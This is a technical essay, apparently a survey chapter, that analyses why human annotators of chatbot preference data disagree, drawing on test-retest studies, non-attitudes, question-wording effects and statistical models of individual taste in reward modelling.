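Keeping only the three most similar labels for each pair would raise agreement even if the labels were meaningless. If five annotators each flipped a coin to choose between A and B, at least three would make the same choice, so the three most similar labels would always be unanimous. The real annotators used a six-point scale, which weakens the effect, and most pairs had only three labels. But Wang, Dong and colleagues (2024) report in *HelpSteer2* that they recruited two more annotators when the first three differed widely on helpfulness. The pairs with five labels were therefore mostly contested ones, where discarding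 the two outliers changes agreement the most.

Filtering gives developers a clearer training signal, but it removes much of what someone studying the residual wants to measure.

Leaving out ties also raises agreement. Casu and colleagues had six people compare 120 pairs of chatbot answers, then excluded one who agreed with the others less than they agreed with each other. The remaining five had an alpha of 0.47. In 63% of their disagreements, one person declared a tie and the other picked an answer, and in the rest they picked different answers. When both picked an answer, the average kappa between pairs of annotators was 0.68, which is about 84% agreement if they chose each side equally often.

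### Ten reasons to disagree

Zhang and colleagues tried to find out why annotators disagree. They counted a pair as *diverging* if annotators preferred different answers, unless all the labels were ties or slight preferences. 39% of MultiPref pairs and 24% of HelpSteer2 pairs diverged. In 11% of all MultiPref pairs and 15% of all HelpSteer2 pairs, each answer had at least one annotator who considered it significantly better.

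The researchers developed a list of ten causes of disagreement from 100 diverging pairs in each dataset. Three of them then coded 50 new pairs from each dataset to check whether they would identify the same causes. A pair could have several causes, so the columns below add up to more than 100%.

| Apparent cause | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| Verbosity: how much detail to give | 38% | 44% |
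| Format: prose, lists or headings | 20% | 32% |
| Underspecified task: which valid reading to answer | 20% | 22% |
| Errors: false, broken or made-up content in an answer | 14% | 24% |
| Aesthetic taste, mostly in creative writing | 14% | 22% |
| Two refusals that decline in different ways | 20% | 0% |
| Safety: whether to decline a risky request | 16% | 0% |
| Complexity: how much expertise to assume | 10% | 10% |
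| One answer complies and the other refuses | 5% | 4% |
| Capabilities: whether to say the task is impossible | 4% | 4% |

In one verbosity example, a user asks whether gold or silver makes a better necklace for a gift. One answer goes through the factors to consider in 356 words, while the other says in 53 words that it depends on the person. People could plausibly prefer either.

The refusal categories show how much the causes of disagreement depend on the prompts. Some of MultiPref's prompts come from a collection designed to elicit harmful answers, while over 95% of HelpSteer2's come from conversations that ChatGPT users chose to share. The percentages are also rough, since a share of 38% has a margin of error of about 10 points in a sample of 100 pairs and 13 points in a sample of 50.

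### Whose reasons they are

Zhang and colleagues conclude that most disagreements come from "individual predilections rather than annotator errors". Their evidence doesn't establish this, because the researchers inferred the reasons themselves. They looked at pairs of answers that they knew people had disagreed about and searched for something that could explain the disagreement. Vodrahalli and colleagues' study had a similar weakness, since GPT-4o explained each choice after being told which answer had won.

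The coders agreed reasonably well. Kappa was 0.59 for MultiPref and 0.58 for HelpSteer2 when only identical sets of causes counted as agreement. A measure that gives credit for partly matching sets was slightly higher, at 0.68 and 0.62. However, the coders could agree on a plausible reason that was not the annotators' actual reason.

The list also has no category for annotators' mistakes. "Errors" refers to errors in the answers, so if an annotator misread an answer or clicked the wrong button, the coders would have had to find a cause in the text. They would usually have found one, because two answers from different models nearly always differ in length or layout. A useful control would be to include pairs on which all annotators agreed, without telling the coders. If the coders still named verbosity as a possible source of disagreement in about 40% of those pairs, the figure would reflect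 how answers differ rather than why people disagree.

The number of diverging pairs doesn't rule out mistakes either. Imagine that everyone shares the same preference on every pair, but 12% of labels are accidental. With four annotators, the share of pairs with at least one dissenting label would be

1 − 0.88⁴ ≈ 40%

This is close to MultiPref's figure, although MultiPref's definition is stricter because it excludes pairs with only slight preferences. Pairs on which annotators strongly preferred opposite answers are harder to dismiss as accidents. Even in those pairs, one annotator may have missed a serious error that another caught.

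The written explanations in HelpSteer2 offer a better test, because researchers could check whether two people who disagreed mention the same attribute but value it differently. These explanations can also be unreliable, but they come from the people who made the choices. Until someone does this, we can say that most diverging pairs contain something people could reasonably disagree about, but not how often the annotators actually disagreed about it.

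### The same attribute in opposite directions

Verbosity and format are at or near the top of the list in both datasets, and Arena's style control already measures them. If people really do disagree about these attributes, a model can include them and still leave their influence in the residual.

Suppose that two answers differ by one unit of length and otherwise match. For 70% of annotators, length has a weight of +2, so they choose the longer answer 88% of the time. For the other 30% it has a weight of −2, so they choose it only 12% of the time. Across the whole group, the longer answer wins with probability

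0.7 × 0.88 + 0.3 × 0.12 ≈ 0.65

Suppose 70% of annotators prefer longer responses, 30% prefer shorter ones, and each follows that preference in 88% of choices. A pooled attribute model would give length a weight of about 0.63, less than a third of its weight for any individual. It would predict 65% of choices correctly, compared with 88% for a model given each annotator's preference. If the two groups were equally large, the pooled weight would be zero, and length would seem irrelevant even though it decided most of the choices. Adding more attributes wouldn't help, because the model already includes the one that annotators disagree about.

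In HelpSteer2, the correlation between an answer's verbosity and its helpfulness rating was only 0.06, down from 0.26 in the original HelpSteer dataset. Wang and colleagues took this as a sign that verbosity influenced the annotators less, and Li's decision trees led to a similar conclusion. Yet verbosity is the most common cause of disagreement that Zhang and colleagues identified in the same dataset. These findings could both be right if some annotators rate detailed answers higher and others rate them lower, because averaging would hide both effects.

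Alternatively, each annotator may like detail in some answers and brevity in others. That would also produce a correlation near zero, but the weights would then need to vary with the prompt, not with the person. Researchers need many labels from the same annotators to tell the two explanations apart. MultiPref's annotators labelled about 225 pairs each and HelpSteer2's about 75, which should be enough to look for stable differences in weights.

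### Different readings of the task

Some annotators who seem to disagree about an answer have interpreted the user's request differently. In one HelpSteer2 conversation, the user writes "Pretend you are a postgresql server." One answer introduces itself as a server for PostgreSQL, a database program, and describes how robust and scalable it is. The other prints a PostgreSQL command prompt and waits for a command. An annotator who thinks the user is learning about databases might choose the first, while one who thinks the user is a programmer setting up a simulation would choose the second.

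HelpSteer2's annotators labelled other people's conversations, so they had to guess what the person who wrote each prompt wanted. Arena visitors vote on answers to their own prompts, so this guesswork shouldn't affect their votes. But an attribute model still doesn't include what each visitor had in mind, so differences in what visitors wanted would remain in the residual even without any misunderstanding.

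Annotators can also interpret the instructions differently. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) point out in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* that "helpful" may mean informative to one annotator, emotionally supportive to another and actionable to a third. Suppose a user writes that they have just lost their job. One answer explains how unemployment benefits work, another offers sympathy, and a third sets out a plan for the next morning. Three annotators could agree on which answer is the most informative, which is the most supportive and which is the most actionable, yet each choose a different one as the most helpful.

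Psychologists call it *measurement non-invariance* when the same question measures different things in different people. Asking the same person again doesn't reveal the problem, because someone who always takes "helpful" to mean "informative" will answer consistently.

Ghafouri and colleagues suggest several ways to detect whether groups of annotators understand "helpful" differently. One is to test for *differential item functioning*. In an ordinary survey, researchers match people from different groups with similar overall scores, then check whether the groups still answer a particular question differently. For preference data, they would need to know who gave each label and have several pairs that test each meaning of "helpful". Another method is factor analysis, which identifies ratings that rise and fall together. If helpfulness is correlated with informativeness in one group and with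 warmth in another, the groups probably understand the word differently. Researchers can also interview annotators about what they thought they were judging.

A more direct approach is to ask half the annotators to choose the more helpful answer, as usual, and the other half to choose the more actionable one. If agreement is much higher in the second group, the vagueness of "helpful" probably caused some of the original disagreement.

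HelpSteer2 provides a rough version of this experiment. While collecting the data, Wang and colleagues clarified how to judge helpfulness when a prompt is unclear, and whether coherence should take earlier turns into account. Weighted kappa rose from 0.465 to 0.706 for helpfulness and from 0.169 to 0.387 for coherence. But they also discarded outlying labels and removed annotators who often disagreed with the rest, so we can't tell how much the clearer instructions contributed. Across all stages, the team and its vendor excluded about half of the annotations.

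Strict rules can increase agreement without necessarily improving measurement, since people may end up agreeing on something that nobody cares about. *Maximizing Signal in Human-Model Preference Alignment* (Kraus and Kroll, 2025) retells a story about researchers who wrote detailed rules for classifying violence on television. Their coders agreed closely, but they put *America's Funniest Home Videos* in the same category as the crime series *Walker, Texas Ranger*. An instruction to choose the more actionable answer could similarly produce consistent labels that don't reflect what users want.

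Most models of disagreement aren't designed to separate its causes. In *Beyond Consensus*, Xu and Jurgens (2026) review more than 110 works and sort the sources of disagreement into the material, the task and the annotator. They conclude that models neglect the first two, and note that the causes interact, since a text can be clear under one set of instructions and ambiguous under another.

### What a forced choice hides

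A label of "A over B" looks the same whether B was unacceptable or almost as good as A. Wang and colleagues gave HelpSteer2's annotators no option to call two answers equally good, so that annotators would look harder for small differences. This may produce more information when there is a real difference, but otherwise it only adds arbitrary choices to the labels.

Chua, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Hidden Consensus*, removed the forced choice. They recruited people in Malaysia and wrote prompts about topics common in Malaysian online discussions, such as religion, language and work. Three language models answered every prompt. Three participants marked each answer as acceptable or unacceptable and gave a short reason. The final data cover 20 participants and 107 prompts.

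Their opening example is the date of Malaysia's independence. The Federation of Malaya became independent in 1957, but Malaysia was formed in 1963, when Malaya joined with Sabah, Sarawak and Singapore. Someone could reasonably accept either year, but an annotator forced to choose would have to mark one as the loser.

On 85 of the 107 prompts (79%), at least two of the three answers were each acceptable to a majority of raters. Picking one winner per prompt would hide this. Answers in third position won on only 14 prompts, but a majority accepted them on 73. Part of this gap may come from how Chua and colleagues broke ties, since 44 prompts had no single most accepted answer.

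The 79% is less remarkable than it sounds. Participants accepted 625 of the 963 answers they rated, or 65%. If they had accepted answers at random at that rate, the chance that at least two out of three raters would accept a given answer would be

0.65³ + 3 × 0.65² × 0.35 ≈ 0.72

and the chance that this would happen for at least two of a prompt's three answers would be

0.72³ + 3 × 0.72² × 0.28 ≈ 0.81

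The result is 80% without intermediate rounding. If participants accepted answers at random, they would also accept more than one answer to a prompt 72% of the time, and the actual figure was 70%. The main results therefore follow almost entirely from participants' general willingness to accept answers. They don't support the title's suggestion that people recognised the same answers as valid.

Chua and colleagues considered whether some participants were accepting answers without much thought. They found no correlation between how many answers people accepted and how often those answers had majority support (r = −0.09). But with 20 participants, only a correlation of about 0.44 or stronger would be statistically significant, so the test could easily have missed a real effect. The participants' written reasons are better evidence that at least some acceptances were thoughtful. For instance,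 one participant might value practical advice about showing political solidarity at work, while another prefers an answer that weighs principle against career.

A sample this small can show that people often accept several answers when the form lets them, at least on contested topics, but not how common this is in Malaysia, let alone among people who ask a chatbot for code or recipes. Chua and colleagues don't claim otherwise. Larger panels would help. *Artificial Hivemind* (2025), for example, collected 25 human ratings for each answer. But researchers would still have to ask the same people twice to find out whether they would accept the same answers a week later.

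## When the same person chooses differently

Suppose the annotator who chose the longer answer about Paris sees the same pair next week and picks "Paris." Neither the answers nor the annotator's stable preference has changed. An attribute missing from the researcher's list can't explain the switch either, because both answers have as much of it as before. Showing the same pair to the same person twice is therefore the most direct test for occasion noise. Developers seldom run this test, and Ghafouri and colleagues note that the most widely used preference datasets rarely contain the repeats it needs.

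### What can spoil a repeat

Ghafouri and colleagues recommend repeating 15 to 20 items per annotator. They also recommend placing at least 20 other items between the two showings, and preferably holding them in separate sessions, so that annotators don't just repeat a choice they remember. In their example, repeating 5% of the items adds only $250 to a $5,000 job.

A longer gap makes memory less of a problem but gives people more time to change their minds. Lambert lists drift during and after labelling among the weaknesses of preference data. In *How Annotation Trains Annotators* (2026), annotators labelled the same texts before and after their main task so that researchers could study how their competence developed. Annotators who improve will have good reason to label some texts differently.

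A third session would help separate learning from noise. If the switches are random, any two of the three sessions should agree equally often. If people have changed their minds for good, the two later sessions should agree with each other more often than either agrees with the first.

Ties cause a different problem, because someone who prefers A on Monday and calls the answers equal on Thursday has neither repeated nor reversed their choice. Such cases may be common, since most disagreements between different annotators in Casu and colleagues' study were also between a tie and a definite choice.

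### Ten people, three days later

*Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* includes a small test of this kind. Participants supplied queries from their ChatGPT history, along with facts about themselves. A language model answered each query twice, once with nine of those facts and once without. Participants then said which answer they would rather receive, and whether it was much or slightly better. Ten participants came back three days later and judged some of the same pairs again without seeing their earlier choices.

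| First choice | Same answer preferred again | Rate | 95% margin of error | Ceiling on accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Much better | 34 of 46 | 73.9% | ±13 points | 74–85% |
| Slightly better | 17 of 29 | 58.6% | ±18 points | 59–71% |
| Both | 51 of 75 | 68.0% | ±11 points | 68–80% |

The last column applies the earlier ceiling formula to each rate. Strong preferences were more consistent, as expected, but the 15-point difference has a margin of error of about 22 points, so it could be due to chance. The real margins are wider because the 75 comparisons came from ten people and aren't fully independent.

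The estimate of occasion noise also depends on how ties are scored. None of the 75 first choices was a tie, and a repeat counted as consistent only if the person preferred the same answer again, so calling the two answers equal counted as inconsistent. If all 24 inconsistent repeats were reversals, occasion noise would make up 64% of the variance in these labels. If all 24 were ties, and we score a tie as halfway between A and B, it would make up only about 32%. The true share is probably in between, since 18% of all judgments in the study were ties.

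The 68% is lower than the roughly 73% agreement between *different* annotators that OpenAI reported for InstructGPT. That would be impossible within one sound dataset, but these rates come from different kinds of pairs. We therefore can't combine them in a variance budget. We also can't calculate B from the memory study, because every participant judged answers to their own queries.

### A model of the strong preferences

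The researchers considered the slight preferences too inconsistent to use, so they fitted an attribute model to 291 strong ones. A language model read labelled pairs ten at a time and proposed criteria that might explain the choices. It then merged about fifty proposals into 12 features. Some are counts, such as the difference in the number of headings. Others, such as how much an answer assumes about the user beyond what is in the query, need an LLM judge.

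A logistic regression on these features correctly predicted 72.8% of the choices made by people whose data it hadn't been trained on. Always picking the answer without personal facts would have been right 55.0% of the time. GPT-5.2 scored 58.1% when asked which answer the user would prefer, and the best result from an existing reward model was 58.8%. Headings and length had the two largest weights, although the study was about memory. Using only the three memory features gave 62.5% accuracy, and using only the other nine gave 67.0%.

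The model may have more left to explain than the researchers' comparison suggests. They describe its 72.8% as approaching the test–retest consistency of 73.9%, which is the bottom of the range for the ceiling. Measured from the 55% baseline, the model achieved 94% of the possible improvement if the ceiling is 74%, and 60% if it is 85%.

The ceiling could be even higher, because the formula assumes that both labels are equally reliable. In this group, the first choice had to be "much better", while the second could be a slight preference or a tie. The first choices are probably less noisy than the repeats, and a model has to predict only the first choices.

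The sampling errors, about 5 points on the model's accuracy and 13 on the consistency rate, are large enough to obscure these distinctions. The features may capture nearly everything predictable about these choices or miss a large part of it. Some of what they miss could be taste, because the within-person ceiling includes each person's stable preferences and the regression has no information about who is choosing. The result also covers only the easier cases, since the researchers left out 382 of the 673 choices that favoured one answer.

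### Answers without opinions

Ghafouri and colleagues draw on survey research to argue that some preference labels don't record a preference. In 1964 the political scientist Philip Converse reported that, on several issues, people's answers to the same question at different times were only weakly related. Many people seemed to have no opinion. Researchers call answers given without an opinion *non-attitudes*. People give them to be cooperative or to avoid looking ignorant, and the distribution of answers can change dramatically when a survey adds an "I don't know" option.

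Paul Slovic described a less extreme case, the *constructed preference*. People often don't have a ready-made ranking of the options, so they build one when asked, from whatever considerations seem relevant at that moment. This can produce reversals. In 1971, Lichtenstein and Slovic found that people would choose one gamble over another but put a higher value on the one they had rejected. People also choose differently when told of a 90% survival rate than when told of a 10% mortality rate.

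Developers have reason to treat non-attitudes and constructed preferences differently. Deleting non-attitudes loses nothing because they contain no information about what people value, but constructed preferences do contain some. Ghafouri and colleagues agree that if someone picks A over B in 75% of contexts, this is a weak preference and it can be reasonable to train on it. Yet in the variance budget, three-quarters of the variance in that person's labels would count as occasion noise, so a large noise share doesn't show that annotators have no preferences.

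### Repeated ratings in PRISM

Ghafouri and colleagues looked for such responses in two datasets of ratings. One comes from *The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues, 2024), in which 1,500 people rated each answer in their conversations on a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect". The software recorded a score from 1 to 100 but didn't show it to them.

Ghafouri and colleagues compared ratings the same person gave to nearly identical material, and counted a gap of at least 15 points as an inconsistency. They found 136 inconsistencies among 683 candidate pairs, or 20%. They also report that the typical annotator was inconsistent on 56% of their own pairs, but this figure seems to come from a much larger pool of about 44,000 pairs, in which the overall rate was 55%.

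That larger pool is hard to interpret. The rate stayed between 54% and 55% whether the similarity threshold was 0.60 or 1.00, although people should become more consistent as the things they rate become more alike. One likely explanation is that many of these pairs contain different answers to the same prompt, which people have good reason to score differently. Even among the 136 inconsistencies, only 65 had both the same prompt and the same answer.

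The researchers then kept the 44 cases in which the same model had also written the answer, and sorted them by what they thought had happened. The average gap was 35 points.

| Classification | Cases | Share | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-attitude | 25 | 57% | A friendly reply to "Hello", rated 10, 50 and 100 |
| Constructed preference | 14 | 32% | A neutral reply about whether Kanye West is a good role model, rated 87 and 54 |
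| Measurement artefact | 4 | 9% | A reply that only repeated the prompt, rated 47 and 1 |
| Genuine but unsettled preference | 1 | 2% | A reply that agreed with a political statement, rated 63 and 85 |

The 57% is a share of 44 cases that the researchers selected for being inconsistent, so it doesn't show that 57% of preference labels are meaningless. The researchers say they can't estimate how common non-attitudes are among labels in general. A first step would be to count how often people gave the same answer a similar score both times.

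The classification also depends on the researchers' interpretation. They called a case a non-attitude mainly when they couldn't think of a plausible preference behind the ratings, so it is unsurprising that all 18 cases about greetings, thanks and the like ended up in that category. But someone who hasn't settled on what the slider measures could give a polite greeting 100 one time because it is exactly what a greeting should be, and 50 another time because there is nothing special about it.

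Some of the repeats may come from a single occasion. After the opening turn of each conversation, PRISM showed people two answers sampled from the same model, and two samples can be identical. In one of the listed cases, a person thanked the model for its advice, and the model replied that it was glad to give tips on investing. The person rated this reply once at 100 and once at 50. The exchange is more likely to have appeared twice on one screen than in two conversations. If so, the person may have assumed that the two sliders should get different scores.

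A person's ratings can also be inconsistent while their choices stay consistent. Kirk and colleagues acknowledge that a slider adds noise within each person's ratings. But if someone rates more generously in one conversation than in another, all the answers' scores rise together and their ranking stays the same.

### The same request in different words

The other dataset comes from *PluriHarms* (Li, Mire and colleagues, 2026), in which 100 people rated the same 150 prompts for harmfulness on a scale from 0 to 100. Nobody rated a prompt twice, so Ghafouri and colleagues compared seven pairs of similar prompts. They judged the two prompts equivalent in three pairs and one prompt more harmful than the other in four.

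For the equivalent pairs, 71% of people's ratings differed by 15 points or less, and 17% differed by more than 30. One person gave 100 to a request for ways to override a nuclear reactor's safety controls and 0 to a differently worded version. Ghafouri and colleagues attribute such gaps to the wording and classify them as constructed preferences.

Their test lacks a baseline, because nobody knows how much the ratings would have differed if the wording had stayed the same. The averages help somewhat. For the reactor prompts, the average rating was 80 with one wording and 65 with the other, so the change moved people in a common direction, though the researchers may have missed a difference in meaning. For a pair about finding security flaws in apps, 22% of people gave ratings more than 30 points apart, but the averages differed by only one point, so people moved in both directions, as they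 would if the gaps were noise.

In 8% of the comparisons on the other four pairs, people rated the more harmful prompt over 15 points lower. Altogether, the researchers classified 78 of 673 comparisons, or 11.6%, as strongly inconsistent. They also report an inconsistency rate of 35.7% for the same comparisons. That figure counts every gap of at least 15 points, including about 106 cases in which people rated the more harmful prompt higher, as the researchers thought they should.

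They also surveyed 15 people using two reworded pairs. One pair showed a significant shift, and two people changed a score by at least 15 points. The sample is too small to show how common such effects are.

### What filtering removes

Ghafouri and colleagues claim that filtering out inconsistent annotators flips the majority harm rating for 18.6% of prompts. If they are right, unreliable annotators would be deciding what counts as harmful for those prompts.

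"Inconsistent" has a different meaning here. For each person, the researchers measured how much ratings varied across all the prompts on a theme, such as privacy or self-harm, and divided this by the variation in random groups of the same person's ratings. They counted a high ratio as inconsistency. People with below-median ratios rated prompts 13 points more harmful on average. The researchers then repeatedly drew panels of five from each half of the annotators and compared their majority verdicts with those of panels drawn from everyone.

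The detailed results don't match the headline figure. The verdict changed for 17 of the 150 prompts with only the more consistent half of the annotators, and for 11 with only the less consistent half. The published figure seems to add the two together, since 28 out of 150 is 18.7%. Filtering out inconsistent annotators would then change about 11.3% of verdicts. Removing half the annotators at random would also change some verdicts, because a panel of five can easily go either way on a borderline prompt. Without a comparison to random removal, we can't say how many of the 17 changes are related to consistency.

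The measure is a bigger problem. Li and colleagues deliberately included prompts that range from harmless to dangerous. Someone who rates a question about preventing self-harm 5 and a request for methods 95 will have a high variance on that theme, while someone who rates both 90 will have a low one. Dividing by the person's overall variation doesn't remove this difference. The filter may therefore exclude people who draw careful distinctions and keep people who rate everything on an alarming subject as harmful. That could also explain why the supposedly consistent half gave higher ratings.

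### Noise or real preference

Li and colleagues interpret the same ratings in almost the opposite way. They conclude that systematic disagreement is "not simply 'noise'", because traits such as education, political affiliation and experience of online abuse help to predict how people rate harm. But these traits explained only 2.3% of the variance, or 6.9% when the model included interactions between them. The rest of the disagreement could be noise or stable personal views that have little to do with demographics, and ratings collected once can't distinguish between the two.

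The conflict with *Diverging Preferences* is similar. Zhang and colleagues attributed most disagreements to individual preferences, while Ghafouri and colleagues argued that many responses reflect no preference. Zhang's team started from conflicting labels between annotators and Ghafouri's from conflicts within one person's ratings, and both inferred the causes from the text. A long answer next to a short one suggests a difference in taste, while a greeting suggests that nobody cares. Researchers would have to measure W and B on the same random sample of pairs to find out how much each explanation accounts for.

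Ghafouri and colleagues respond to the objection that their annotators may simply have been inattentive. They say the inconsistencies depend on content and wording, and persist among people who pass attention checks and rate clear-cut items consistently. This isn't very convincing. Attention checks catch people who ignore the task, not those whose attention lapses briefly. Lapses would also depend on content, because people have little reason to concentrate on a reply to "Hello".

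Richer noise models could accommodate these inconsistencies, for instance by estimating a separate reliability for each annotator and each item. Ghafouri and colleagues agree, but argue that different causes need different remedies. Developers should discard non-attitudes, rewrite questions that people misunderstand, and collect constructed preferences more carefully, but they can't choose among these remedies from a single measure of noise.

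This is a good argument for anyone planning a new dataset, but it is weaker for training on labels that already exist, because a noise model that learns to give greetings no weight has the same effect as deleting them. Ghafouri and colleagues add that inconsistency is biased towards lenient harm ratings, which ordinary noise models handle poorly, but their evidence for this comes from the theme-based measure. They leave open whether filtering or weighting by consistency would produce better reward models.

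### How the question changes the answer

Some influences on a choice don't show up when people answer the same form twice. One is whether they rate answers or compare them. *Peering Through Preferences* (2023) compared scores annotators gave to two answers side by side with scores for each answer on its own. The implied rankings conflicted in 58% of 500 comparisons. The researchers suggest that people focus on different qualities when they see two answers together, much as Lichtenstein and Slovic's gamblers did when they switched from choosing to pricing. But a ranking can favor either answer or be a tie, so even random rankings would conflict only about two-thirds of the time if all three outcomes were equally common. Unless the same people gave both sets of scores, some of the conflict is also ordinary disagreement between annotators.

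Ratings also vary because people use scales differently. In *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor* (2026), a study of aesthetic judgments, one annotator gave the highest or lowest of five scores 10% of the time and another 81% of the time. When annotators compared items in pairs, their rankings were closer to the group's consensus, with correlations of 0.78 to 0.92, compared with 0.71 to 0.87 for ratings. Annotators still differed in how often they declared ties, from never to about a quarter of comparisons.

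What people say they value also varies with the setting. Before their conversations, PRISM's participants rated how much qualities such as factuality and creativity mattered to them. Kirk and colleagues found that these ratings correlated only weakly with the reasons participants later gave for preferring particular answers. An attribute model with survey-based weights could therefore predict choices badly even if everyone had answered the survey honestly.

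The order of the answers can also affect which one a person picks. Researchers commonly randomise the order, as in *HREF* (2024), a test of how well models follow instructions. This keeps a habit of picking the left-hand answer from favouring one model, but doesn't remove the noise the habit adds. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*, GPT-5.2, used as a judge, picked the same answer in both orders for only 77.7% of pairs, though this doesn't show how strongly order affects people. Ghafouri and colleagues propose measuring that by showing each person the same pair in both orders, but they didn't run this test.

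In *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues tried to change how people choose. They taught participants a game in which a delivery vehicle loses a point for every move, gains one for every coin and gains 50 for reaching its destination. Participants then compared two short stretches of driving, which they could judge by the points collected so far or by how close the driver's decisions came to the best possible ones. A stretch that picks up a coin but leads away from the destination may look good by the first standard and bad by the second.

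When the researchers displayed one of these measures next to each path, participants' choices moved towards it (about 40 people per group). Training people to use either measure also shifted their choices towards it (ten people per group). When another group of trainees moved on to a different game, only the training in counting points had a significant effect.

In another experiment, the researchers changed only the question and tested each wording on nine people. Compared with "Which path do you prefer?", asking which path had better immediate outcomes produced a small but significant shift towards counting points. Asking which path reflected better decision-making had no significant effect. In a version of the game that involved chance, asking which path people would prefer to start with significantly shifted choices towards a standard the researchers hadn't been aiming for.

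All participants had learned the same scoring rules, so the interventions seem to have changed how people applied those rules rather than what they wanted the vehicle to achieve. The groups were small, though, and scoring paths in a game is much simpler than judging a chatbot's advice. The experiments also compared different people, so they don't show how often one person would switch if someone reworded the question.

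Researchers can miss a wording effect like this even in a dataset with many repeated judgments. If "Which answer is more helpful?" makes most annotators favour detail, they will favour it on both occasions and agree with each other more often. The effect will then appear as shared preference in the variance budget, and detail will get a large weight in an attribute model. A developer can detect this by randomly assigning annotators to different versions of the question. Outsiders usually have less information. D'Alonzo, Kreuter and Booth (2026), who treat the collection of human feedback as a form of survey design, examined OpenAI's public documents since 2017 and concluded that current disclosure about RLHF is too limited for meaningful outside evaluation.

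## Individual taste

Suppose that a hundred annotators each see the Paris pair once and 70 of them choose A. They could be divided, with 70 who would always choose A and 30 who would always choose B. They could also be alike, each leaning towards A and choosing it seven times out of ten. Or 40 might always want A while the other 60 have no preference and click at random, which adds another 30 votes for A. All three populations produce the same labels, but they have very different variance budgets:

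| Population | Agreement between people (B) | Agreement with oneself (W) | Shared | Personal | Noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Divided | 58% | 100% | 16% | 84% | 0% |
| Wavering | 58% | 58% | 16% | 0% | 84% |
| Partly indifferent | 58% | 70% | 16% | 24% | 60% |

Only W distinguishes the three populations, and one label per person gives no estimate of W.

Saravanan and colleagues calculate that, with a 70% majority, stable personal differences could account for anywhere from 0% to 84% of the variance, and up to 60% of the responses could come from people with no preference. The two figures can't add up to more than 84%. If two populations produce the same labels, any test to tell them apart will be wrong at least half the time for one of them.

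Repeated labels solve the problem, but a single pair needs many labels. The researchers simulated a rule for deciding whether to average the labels, personalise, or ask for more information. For one pair and 95% confidence, their formula guarantees the right decision with about 36,000 single labels and 9,000 repeats. That covers the worst case, and in the simulations 512 single labels and at most 64 repeats per pair were enough. Nobody collects even 512 labels on one pair of answers, so in practice researchers have to estimate the personal part as an average over many pairs.

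Small panels bias this estimate too. If 70% of annotators prefer one option in a pair and five annotators label the pair once each, squaring their average label underestimates the personal part by 17 percentage points. The variance budget avoids this bias by multiplying the labels of two different annotators.

### Linking labels to people

Anonymous labels also hide the strength of people's preferences. In *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences*, Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues (2025) assume that annotators belong to types, each with its own reward for every answer. They prove that anonymous labels can't show which answer has the highest average reward when there are at least two answers, two types and a choice rule that varies continuously with reward. They also prove that minimising an average loss on anonymous data, which is how nearly all training methods fit a model,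 can't reliably estimate how much rewards vary between types.

Both results depend on the labels being anonymous. If a dataset links labels from the same person, the variation becomes measurable. Let p be the chance that a given annotator chooses A, and define two averages over annotators:

J₁ = average of p², J₂ = average of p(1 − p)

J₁ is how often one person would choose A twice, and J₂ is how often they would choose A and then B. The variance of p between people is then

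J₁ − (J₁ + J₂)²

For the divided population, J₁ is 0.7 and J₂ is 0, so the variance is 0.7 − 0.49 = 0.21. For the wavering population, J₁ is 0.49 and J₂ is 0.21, so the variance is 0.49 − 0.49 = 0. (Multiplying these variances by four gives the personal shares in the table.) Shirali and colleagues then divide the variance by the squared slope of the choice rule to get an approximate variance of rewards.

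Their method doesn't need anyone to judge the same pair twice. A network learns how one person's choices on two different pairs are related, and the researchers then query it with the same pair in both positions. This would let them use datasets that have annotator identities but no repeats. The risk is that the network has to extrapolate, because identical pairs are more alike than any it has seen. The researchers tested this correction only in an artificial setting with three types of user and 40 possible answers.

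### Three answers instead of two

Chidambaram, Seetharaman and Syrgkanis (2024), in *Direct Preference Optimization with Unobserved Preference Heterogeneity*, found a way to learn about taste from one choice per person. They assume that an annotator's score for an answer is a weighted sum of known features, that the weights differ between people, and that choices follow the logistic rule. They ask whether infinitely many annotators, each making one choice, would reveal the distribution of the weights.

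When each choice is between two answers, vote shares don't reveal how weights differ across annotators. If half the population has some set of weights and the other half has exactly the opposite, every pair splits 50–50, whatever the weights are. The same algebra shows that unevenly split populations can be indistinguishable too. In the earlier example, 70% of annotators have a weight of +2 on length and 30% have −2. Their vote shares on every possible pair are the same as those of a population in which 40% have a weight of +2 and 60% don't care about length.

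With three answers, the two populations separate. Suppose that a short, a medium and a long answer differ by one unit of length each and are otherwise equal:

| Population | Prefers the longer of two, one unit apart | Chooses long of three | Chooses medium | Chooses short |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70% like length, 30% dislike it | 65% | 61% | 12% | 27% |
| 40% like length, 60% don't care | 65% | 55% | 25% | 21% |

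Few people with a strong view in either direction want the medium answer, so the smaller its share of the vote, the more divided the population is.

Chidambaram and colleagues take the general theorem from econometrics. One choice among at least three answers per person identifies the whole distribution of weights if

- the distribution doesn't have such heavy tails that its moments fail to determine it (normal and uniform distributions both qualify);
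- the features of the answers vary in every direction around zero;
- people's weights are unrelated to the prompts and answers they see.

The last condition fails when annotators write their own prompts, because someone who likes detail may also ask questions that call for it. The logistic rule is also a strong assumption, because it fixes in advance what random choice among three answers looks like.

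The theorem recovers only the distribution of weights at the moment of choosing. McFadden's argument about random and fixed values implies that the labels would be the same whether each annotator kept a fixed weight or drew a new one from that distribution each morning. Given the logistic rule, a single choice among three answers can therefore show that weights vary, but not whether they vary between people or between days.

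The practical gains were modest even with simulated annotators who fit the assumptions. The researchers invented three personalities, two of them exact opposites, and gave each simulated person one choice between short phrases describing behaviour. A single pooled model predicted the two opposed personalities' preferences with 52% accuracy on average. Sorting people into types raised this to 53% when they chose between two phrases and 58% when they chose among three. Models trained on plenty of data with the true types reached 77%. For the third personality, the pooled model did better than either sorting method.

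A researcher with many labels from one person can estimate that person's weights directly. Chidambaram and colleagues show that this requires at least as many sufficiently different comparisons as there are features. That minimum is optimistic, because their calculation assumes the researcher knows the person's exact probability of choosing each answer, while a single label shows only which answer the person chose.

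### A weight for each annotator

A *random-slopes model* avoids some of this cost by using what people have in common. Movva and colleagues fitted one to Community Alignment, which records who gave each label. They took each feature from their sparse autoencoder in turn and modelled the choice of annotator a as

P(A preferred) = σ( α + β_a z + γ ℓ ), where β_a ~ N(β, τ²)

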